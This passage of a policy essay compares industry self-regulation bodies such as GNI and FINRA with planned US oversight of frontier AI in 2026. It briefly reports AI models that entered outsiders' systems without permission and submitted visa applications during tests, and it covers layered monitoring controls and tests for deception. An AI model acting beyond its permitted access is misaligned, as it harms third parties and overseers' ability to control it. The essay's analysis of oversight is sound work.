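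The assessor needs the company's permission to include non-public information in the report. When the task force questions the assessor, its members are not allowed to ask for confidential information that the report omits. The board may therefore know that something is missing but be unable to find out what.

Assessors' access to documents was a problem from the start. The Global Network Initiative's *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that claims of lawyer–client privilege had limited it. The legal advice a company receives about a secret government order may be the best evidence of whether it resisted, but companies are most likely to withhold this sort of document.

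GNI argues that confidentiality is necessary for frank discussion, because companies would not bring difficult cases to a board that includes their critics if the details were likely to become public. That is probably true, and the board does learn things that outsiders never would. But the public sees mostly aggregated and anonymised cases, so it has to take the board's verdict largely on trust.

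### Thirty assessments and no failures

GNI's board found in the first cycle that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were making good-faith efforts. It found all five companies assessed in 2015/16 compliant, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments*. The next two cycles covered 11 companies each, and the board found all of them compliant. None of these 30 assessments led to a published finding of non-compliance.

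The standard helps explain this, because a company passes if it is making a "good faith effort" to implement the principles "with improvement over time". It can make serious mistakes and still pass, and a company that starts from a low level has plenty of room to improve. GNI says it can't determine whether a company with billions of users acted properly on each of thousands of government requests. Membership is also voluntary, so the worst companies may never join.

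These explanations are reasonable, but a perfect record makes the verdict nearly useless for telling one company from another. A board on which companies can block a finding against a peer would also be likely to produce such a record. GNI has lesser sanctions, such as corrective steps and special review, and members may press a company in private long before a vote. Outsiders have no good way to tell effective private pressure from reluctance to offend.

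One member, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had already reached the less charitable conclusion. In *Why We’re Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), it complained that the board had "retreated" from examining whether companies met GNI's standards. It also objected to the terms on which GNI was about to admit seven telecoms companies, and doubted that a body with an annual budget of well under a million dollars could do the job. GNI admitted the companies anyway, which made its membership larger and more useful to study, but the centre's complaint about how the board judges companies still fits the record ten years later.

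### A larger GNI takes up AI

GNI has since changed its procedure more than its standard. The wider Accountability Committee now does much of the reviewing that the board used to do. Assessments are done in groups spread over the cycle, and a company can bring a current case to the committee before its assessment and get advice while it may still be useful. *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) puts the membership at 125, after 19 organisations and experts joined during 2025.

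Six members completed assessments that year: Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African telecoms company MTN and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes recommendations that are mostly about organisation. Zoom should set up a human rights function under a senior manager, MTN should simplify its handbook for local staff, and Wikimedia should write down a consistent procedure for government demands. These suggestions are sensible, but users can learn very little from them about how any company responded to government demands it should have refused.

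The results came out in November 2026, and results for companies assessed in 2026 will follow in 2027. Such a delay may be tolerable when assessing a company's human rights procedures, but a frontier AI safety board with the same delay would often judge a model that its developer had already replaced.

The assessments have begun to touch on AI, for example on how Zoom examines the privacy risks of its AI features. GNI also started a project with the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi to give academics and civil society more influence at the AI summit that India held in February 2026. In a briefing for that project, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, Sengupta (2026) describes its aim as bringing underrepresented voices into AI governance. The project concerns who takes part in meetings that others run, and GNI does not assess whether frontier models are safe.

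AppLogic Networks, previously called Sandvine, will be a more revealing test of GNI. Global Network Initiative's *News & Media Releases* announced it as a full member in November 2026, after a year as an observer. In 2024 the United States restricted the company's access to American technology because Egypt's government had used its products for censorship and surveillance, then lifted the restrictions after the company promised reforms. Membership may help hold it to those promises. It also gives the company some respectability well before its first independent assessment, because observers aren't independently assessed and new members start by assessing themselves.

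### Two NGOs that walked out

If the verdicts are always favourable, an NGO's strongest remaining protest is to leave. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group that had helped to create GNI, resigned on 10 October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden began to reveal the scale of American surveillance.

EFF (2013) explained in its resignation letter that companies could not discuss secret orders from the American government. Even an independent auditor could not reveal what the law made a company hide. EFF would therefore no longer sign joint statements that relied on companies' claims about the security of their products.

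EFF thanked GNI for helping to make the companies more careful about censorship and surveillance, and promised to keep working with the companies directly. It did not accuse them of bad faith. It resigned because of the limits on what the assessments could establish, and its judgement was correct. Under GNI's current rules, a company may still withhold relevant information when the law prohibits disclosure.

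Six weeks after EFF left, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) joined a call for Congress to reform surveillance law, in *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform* (2013). In January 2014 several companies won permission to publish rough totals of the secret orders they received, but only after suing the government. The leaks and the lawsuits probably did more to bring this about than EFF's resignation. EFF never returned, and still says it left because information was blocked.

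Access Now, another digital rights group, made a different complaint when it left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the partnership in 2016 to develop good practice with NGOs and researchers. They gave non-profit members an equal share of board seats. Access Now said it had not seen the partnership change how its member companies behaved or make them consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on some uses of facial recognition, which the partnership did not support.

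EFF had left because the law kept it from learning what companies did, whereas Access Now left because its presence seemed to make no difference. Its departure had little effect on the partnership, which had about a hundred members, many of them non-profits, and kept publishing voluntary guidance, including a 2023 guide to releasing large AI models. The partnership had never promised to judge whether its members followed such guidance, so Access Now's departure could not discredit its judgments.

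### When leaving works as a check

Both groups could be replaced, which weakened their threat to leave. Under GNI's current charter, if an NGO gives up its board seat, its constituency chooses a successor, and the remaining NGOs share the vote until then. If the organisation that objects most strongly resigns, it leaves the decision to those that object less.

The threat is much greater if NGOs leave together. GNI's board has no quorum unless at least half of the representatives from each constituency are present, and EITI's needs at least one person from civil society. If every NGO walked out and no others would take their seats, neither board could lawfully decide anything. NGOs therefore have a collective veto, but they can use it only if groups with different aims, some of which have company funding to lose, agree to act at the same time.

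EITI gives NGOs a further advantage inside each country, because validation tests whether civil society can take part freely. When Azerbaijan's NGOs could no longer take part freely, their absence counted against the government. GNI assesses companies' conduct, and an NGO's departure does not affect any company's result.

The demand also has to be something the body can grant. EFF wanted a change in American surveillance law, which GNI's companies had no power to make. They could have the board appoint and pay the assessors, so refusing that demand would be harder to excuse.

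An NGO also needs to be able to explain publicly why it is leaving. EFF could do so because its case rested on newspaper reports. GNI's non-disclosure policy covers even the existence of confidential discussions, so a member that resigned over something it read in an assessment would have to leave without disclosing its best evidence. The charter's penalty for breaking the policy is removal, which would do little to deter an NGO that had already resigned but would discourage one that hoped to stay and argue. The most worrying evidence on a frontier AI board would often be confidential, so NGOs would need a right to publish at least the general reason for a resignation.

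## FINRA: an industry-funded regulator under a public supervisor

An American stockbroker can't leave the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and stay in business, whereas a company that dislikes GNI's verdict can leave GNI. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it. It oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 people who work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA punishes its members far more often than EITI or GNI does, but much of its power comes from the law and the SEC, and its record in protecting investors is mixed.

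In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The idea appeals to AI executives because companies would pay for the body instead of taxpayers, people who understand the models would help write the tests, and the scheme could start voluntarily. Kahn (2026) adds in *A FINRA for AI?* that this form suits a White House that doesn't want to license AI models.

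### A board with a public majority

FINRA lists 23 board seats: ten for industry governors, twelve for public governors and one for the chief executive. Its by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Neither governments nor NGOs hold seats, so this is not strictly a mixed board. The government instead supervises FINRA through the SEC.

Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee proposes. Investors therefore cannot remove a public governor who neglects them. The chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor from the brokerage Raymond James.

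If everyone attends and a simple majority decides, the twelve public governors can pass a motion on their own. The ten industry governors can pass one with the support of the chief executive and one public governor. A public majority this small protects investors only if nearly all of its members are independent in practice.

Brokers cannot threaten to stop funding FINRA the way companies on a voluntary board can. In 2025, regulatory fees based on factors such as trades, income and staff supplied 60 per cent of FINRA's $1.66 billion operating revenue. The rest came from charges for services such as qualification exams, and from contracts, mostly with exchanges. FINRA may spend fines only for certain purposes, such as investor education, which reduces its incentive to fund salaries through fines.

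The board still sets FINRA's fees, although it must file any change with the SEC. In 2025 it gave member firms $150 million in rebates, about twice the $74.2 million in fines recorded in FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The rebates do not prove that FINRA is lenient, because it aims to break even over time and, even after paying them, made $252.8 million that year, mostly from investments. But the board could have spent the money on more examiners. Instead, FINRA set its 2026 budget for operating expenses about 10 per cent below the 2025 budget.

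### How a rule gets through

Rule 4111, on brokerages with a long history of misconduct, shows where the industry and the SEC can each influence FINRA's rules. FINRA economists Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin had found in 2015 that misconduct was predictable. The fifth of brokers their model rated riskiest accounted for more than 55 per cent of cases of harm to investors.

In May 2019, FINRA published a draft rule that would let it make the worst firms set money aside, so that some would be left for customers who won claims against them. Member firms can shape a proposal at this stage because they sit on the committees that advise the staff, can send comments like anyone else, and have governors who vote on whether the board sends it to the SEC. They can also push the board to loosen old rules. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization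 Initiative* reports that after the board approved five proposals at its first meeting of 2026, Curtis said they were "reducing unnecessary burdens on member firms".

FINRA filed Rule 4111 with the SEC in November 2020. The SEC held its own comment period, then opened a longer review. FINRA amended the text in May 2021, and the SEC approved it that July. The rule took effect in January 2022, more than two and a half years after the first draft.

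The SEC must reject a proposed rule that it cannot find consistent with federal securities law. It seldom has to, since FINRA can withdraw a proposal that seems likely to fail. In 2021, FINRA withdrew a proposed rule on erasing customers' complaints from brokers' public records after critics told the SEC it was too weak. FINRA filed a stricter version in 2022, which the SEC approved in 2023. The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's existing rules without waiting for FINRA to propose a change.

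FINRA may not use a rule even after it is approved. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year of its new power. Using public records, SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The threat of the label may have done some good, since a firm that meets the criteria for the first time can avoid it by cutting staff, but labeling none of the 13 is a poor start for a rule that took so long to make.

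### Many penalties, few for large firms

FINRA can fine or suspend firms and individuals, bar people from the industry and expel firms. The annual figures in FINRA's *Key Statistics* add up to 20 expelled firms and 1,289 barred individuals from 2020 through 2025. GNI's board, by comparison, did not fail any company in 30 assessments.

FINRA has recently brought fewer cases. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22 per cent from 552 in 2024. It also counted ten fines of $1 million or more, down from 15 (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). FINRA counts cases differently and reported 730 new ones for 2024. Fewer cases could mean better behaviour or a more lenient regulator, and neither count shows which.

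The enforcement trends for small and large firms are more worrying. Lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* found that formal actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 per cent since 2020, while those against large firms had fallen by about 32 per cent. This is roughly what Stigler would have expected. But small firms may break more rules, and the lawyers left open whether FINRA was targeting small firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

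The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used FINRA's public register to follow every financial adviser registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015. Seven per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 per cent. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year.

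The study counts some settlements with customers as misconduct, though a firm may settle a weak claim to save money. It also has no comparison group of brokers without FINRA, so it cannot show how much misconduct FINRA prevents. But it shows that FINRA let many repeat offenders keep working while publishing the records that identified them. Publishing those records was still valuable, because nobody could have done the study without them.

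The same economists examined about 9,000 disputes between customers and brokers, which customers usually have to take to FINRA's arbitrators instead of a court. Both sides receive the same random list of arbitrators, strike out names they don't want and rank the rest. Arbitrators with a history of favouring the industry were about 40 per cent more likely to be chosen than those who favoured customers. The rules are the same for both sides, but a brokerage that has been through many cases knows whom to strike out, while most customers are there for the first time. GNI's companies have a greater advantage, since they choose their own assessors.

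### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff's investment business, which collapsed in December 2008, had reported about $65 billion in customer accounts, most of it invented. Allen Stanford used a brokerage that FINRA regulated to sell about $7 billion in certificates of deposit issued by his bank in Antigua.

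A committee of FINRA's board investigated both failures in 2009. It found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had given credible warnings that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. Staff had doubted whether they had authority over the certificates. In Madoff's case, FINRA had no jurisdiction over the advisory business where the fraud took place, but its examiners regularly visited his brokerage and missed signs that deserved a closer look.

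Poor skills and narrow ideas about jurisdiction probably mattered more than capture in the Madoff and Stanford cases, because the SEC, a public agency with more power and no industry governors, failed in much the same way. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never investigated them properly. SEC examiners had also suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. Industry influence may still have played a part at FINRA, as Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor then owned.

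The SEC's supervision of FINRA has had gaps too. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the SEC had done little or no checking of FINRA's governance and executive pay. Having a public supervisor therefore doesn't ensure that anyone looks closely at the board.

### How independent are the public governors?

PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, argued in its 2017 *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors were too close to Wall Street. The review singled out five sitting public governors and one former one. InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest* names two of them. Eileen Murray was co-chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater. William Heyman, FINRA's chairman, was chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers after a long career in the securities industry. He had served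 on the board from 2005 to 2016 and returned the following July.

Neither post necessarily broke FINRA's rules, which bar public governors only from having a "material business relationship" with a broker, dealer or self-regulatory organisation. A hedge fund or an insurer can have a large interest in how brokers behave without being one. The test also doesn't cover a person's past career or outlook, the usual sources of what Kwak called cultural capture, so a public governor can pass it without being fully independent.

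PIABA's members make their living from claims against brokers, so they too have an interest, although a law professor co-wrote the report. In a reply printed in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Board Rife With Conflicts* (2017), FINRA pointed to a notice it had issued that March seeking comments from outsiders. By April 2018 it had also put more information about its board online, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say* (2018). The meetings stayed closed, and outsiders got a short video after each one.

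These steps made FINRA somewhat more open but did not change who counts as a public governor. Of the twelve public governors on the board's July 2026 list, Moira Kilcoyne had been a senior executive at Morgan Stanley and Tim Carter at Piper Sandler, both firms in the industry. Several others came from regulators, and Heather Traeger works for the Texas teachers' pension fund. None of the twelve is listed as working for an organisation of small investors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* uses "composition drift" for the worry that public members' conflicts can pull a board away from public priorities.

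There is a case for giving public seats to former insiders, since a governor who has never worked near the securities business may have to believe whatever the staff or the industry governors tell her. But the board doesn't need former insiders in most of the public seats, because its ten industry governors already supply that knowledge. A governor's past career is only a reason for suspicion, and closed meetings make it hard to tell whether it affected any decision.

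### Alpine's challenge

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has been in court since October 2022 trying to have the whole arrangement declared unconstitutional. FINRA had accused it in 2019 of charging unreasonable fees, trading without permission and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022, a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine argued that FINRA uses government power, so the president should control its officers and the firms it prosecutes should have the protections of a court. It also argued that Congress could not give such power to a private body.

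While Alpine's internal appeal was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel it. FINRA had found that Alpine broke the panel's cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm this way until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. FINRA filed a rule change the same day to give firms more time to seek SEC review, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025).

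Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit on 23 April 2026. She rejected seven of its eight claims and held that the last, on the right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court. She reasoned that FINRA is private and that the SEC can change its rules and review its penalties. One of Alpine's lawyers told Financial Planning that the firm would appeal (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). In a separate proceeding, FINRA's appeal body upheld Alpine's original expulsion but cut the restitution to $802,678. In April 2025, Alpine asked the SEC to review that case, and the SEC has since granted three extensions.

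On review, the SEC once threw out $1.6 million in FINRA fines on Alpine's affiliate and its officers, together with a lifetime ban on the affiliate's founder. Even the winning side's lawyers, in The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*, called this "extremely rare". Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for other brokers, calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA's own procedure produced, but the reversal shows that this goes too far.

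The jury question is probably the greater threat to FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its in-house judges to fine someone for fraud without a jury. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that in June 2026 another federal appeals court ruled for the regulators against a brokerage owner but also raised doubts about in-house trials.

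Howell's reasoning also creates a problem for anyone who wants FINRA's governors to be more independent. Letting the SEC or the president appoint them would free them from the board's own nominating committee, but it would also make FINRA look more like a government agency and weaken the argument that has so far protected it in court.

### What a private body could copy

An industry could set up parts of FINRA by itself, but other parts need a law and a public supervisor.

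| Feature of FINRA | Could a private body copy it alone? |
|---|---|
| Public majority on the board | Yes, through its by-laws, and it could use a stricter test of independence |
| Fees from members | Yes, but a member can stop paying by leaving |
| Inspections and a public register of misconduct | Yes, if members agree by contract to open their records |
| Fines | Only under a contract, and mainly against members that want to stay |
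| Expulsion that puts a firm out of business | No, because the law has to make membership compulsory |
| Rules for the whole industry | No, because firms outside the body can ignore them |
| Outside review of rules and penalties | Partly. Independent arbitrators could hear appeals, but they could not impose a rule that the board refused to write |

Antitrust law is a further obstacle, because a court may treat an agreement among competitors to limit what they sell as a cartel. The SEC's supervision gives FINRA's members some protection from that charge, but AI companies that agreed on safety limits among themselves would not have that protection.

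FINRA's history shows one way an industry association can move from voluntary to compulsory membership. Brokers founded its predecessor in 1939, a year after Congress allowed such associations to register with the SEC, and for decades a broker could legally stay out. But staying out was expensive, because the law let members deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other. Congress made membership compulsory only in 1983. The association therefore had some power over brokers before it had a legal monopoly, although that power depended on a privilege granted by Congress.

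## American bodies for frontier AI in 2026

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body whose board would include AI companies, the government and independent experts. By December two separate efforts had taken its place. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own, while a task force of federal officials followed up on voluntary promises by six companies. Neither effort has a known seat for NGOs or a stated penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

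### The July proposal

The US government had no settled way of handling dangerous models that summer. An executive order had set up a voluntary 30-day review in which companies could show national security agencies the models most capable of cyberattacks, but the government had no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In June, however, the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

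In an essay published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed a regular procedure. The standards body would choose and update a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Its developer would voluntarily submit it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

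Companies would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret from the companies, so that developers could not tune their models to the questions.

Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and other experts. They would sit alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. That would be a true mixed board, unlike FINRA's. But in his essay he doesn't explain who would choose the independent members, and he proposes no seats for NGOs. The way members are chosen is also the weak point of FINRA's public majority.

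Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a public regulator instead, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

### How the federal version stalled

On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In this version the watchdog would report to a Treasury official, according to Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration.

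李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the summary, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

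If this is right, two chief executives helped to stop a federal watchdog before it had a board. That is strong evidence of influence but weaker evidence of capture, because the industry was divided and three of its largest companies, including OpenAI, had wanted the federal body. Political donations don't easily explain the result either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave 25 million dollars in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

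### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. The three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no sign of a launch by early December.

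The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also accredit independent auditors and spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

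The group was also discussing names for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list.

Two possible scientific advisers have knowledge the Authority needs but would also have conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes heads METR, a non-profit that already tests the companies' models and might want the Authority's accreditation. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Either could help keep the Authority honest, though each would need to recuse themselves from some decisions or give up a post. Choosing Barnes would put an NGO leader in the organisation without giving NGOs a vote.

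The companies had not settled who could join the Authority or how members would vote. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that they had not set out any enforcement powers either. The comparison with FINRA is therefore generous. Mackenzie Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the Authority has no equivalent overseer. Without that oversight, its founders could ignore a ruling or stop funding it.

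### The accord of 29 September

Five days after the plan for the Authority became public, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order put no duties on the companies.

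The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company should have. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all three and make sure problems get fixed.

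Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outsiders' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

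They also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. This may matter because AI companies had complained that antitrust law kept them from coordinating on safety, and Austin thinks the accord "looks a lot like a soft antitrust waiver". Such a waiver would be unreliable, because the administration can change its mind and a presidential signature does not stop a competitor or a customer from suing. Trump had also threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against companies that tried to slow AI development. Companies can therefore feel fairly safe agreeing on tests, but much less safe agreeing to delay a model that fails those tests.

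### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said on the day of the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force. He did not say then what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

Four officials lead the Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who from 2017 to 2020 chaired the SEC, which supervises FINRA. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, Scott Kupor, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Neither companies nor NGOs have seats, although the Force is supposed to engage with industry and "public groups", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Officials can disregard a consultation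 more easily than they can disregard a voting member.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

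The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test. The Force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar problems. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

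Ferguson is in an awkward position because he now helps manage the government's relationship with companies that his agency may take to court. The morning after the signing, he disclosed that the FTC was already investigating several signatories over possible harm to consumers. The possibility of FTC action gives the Force some leverage that its charter may not provide. It also makes it hard for companies to tell whether the Force's requests are voluntary, and the public can't tell whether the FTC is going easier on companies that cooperate.

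### Auditors by 31 December

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the leaders of the Force met the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These commitments come from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

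Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It adds a little, because from 1 January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. But the deadline is only for hiring an auditor, and there is no date for finishing an audit. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that the White House did not define the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor.

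The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. The Standards Authority was meant to accredit auditors and supply a common standard, but it may not exist by then. California registered AI auditors in September, and Gadinis asked what standards they would be inspecting against. For now, each company will choose its own auditor and write its own minimum standards, which is even weaker than GNI's system of accredited assessors.

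The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own directors, so the Force won't necessarily see them. Gadinis gives a good reason to doubt that oversight by directors is enough. OpenAI designed its non-profit board as a check on its chief executive, but Gadinis writes that the board "dissolved on contact with him".

### The six questions

| Question | Standards Authority (planned) | Accord and Super Intelligence Force |
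|---|---|---|
| Who sits and votes? | The companies have not decided | Officials only |
| Who prepares the agenda? | A working group set up by three companies | The Force's leaders, who hear from the companies through an industry group |
| Who pays? | The companies | Taxpayers for the Force; each company for its own auditor |
| Who holds the information? | The companies, unless the Authority runs its own tests | The companies, apart from what they report to the Force |
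| Who can stop a decision? | Any founder could leave | Any company can miss a deadline, though officials have other ways to press it |
| Who checks the result? | Nobody yet | Each company's auditor and its own directors |

The industry group is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. Faisal reports that communication between the Force and the companies will now run through the forum instead of separate channels. This saves officials time, but it also lets the companies settle their differences before the government hears from them. Their common position may then leave out the view of a firm that favours a stricter rule. Constituencies at the Global Fund also settle on common positions, but NGOs and governments have their own votes there.

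The government's real power comes from outside the accord. Its export-control order in June froze Anthropic's models, and an FTC investigation can be very costly. These tools make the Force harder for companies to ignore than EITI or GNI. But the accord doesn't specify when officials will use them, which lets the government act quickly but also lets it favour some companies over others.

### The fear of a closed club

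Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the answer, but Stigler's account of how industries use regulation to keep out rivals gives good reason to take the charge seriously.

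Open-source developers have the most to fear because they publish their models for anyone to download and modify, and often lack the money that the largest companies can spend on tests, security and audits. There is also a sound safety argument for covering them, because nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied, as a company can with one that runs on its own servers. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models could have dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control.

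His proposal would exempt every model below the frontier threshold, including most of those from start-ups and universities. That lowers costs for small developers but makes control over the threshold very valuable. Under the companies' later plan, the Standards Authority would set it. Meta and many open-source developers would probably avoid the first round of assessments, then come under the same standards once their models became capable enough. If they were not members by then, they would have to follow rules their competitors wrote.

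The Authority has not published a standard, so it has not excluded anyone yet. One safeguard would be to give open-source developers a vote on the threshold, as Hassabis's original board could have done. Another would be to publish the reasons for each change to the threshold, so that outsiders could see whether a new test measured danger or just favored companies with large compliance departments.

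Not everyone expects the Authority to matter much. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up new organisations.

### The case for starting with industry

Gadinis makes the best case for building on what companies already do. He argues that since the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so an AI regulator would enforce whatever the current president wanted.

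He also points out that companies have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. The leading ones publish frameworks naming the capabilities that would stop a launch. In the spring of 2026, METR spent a month with unreleased models at four companies. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 in its internal review of sensitive uses, and through that review it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In his view, the European Union copied the companies' system almost intact in its AI Act.

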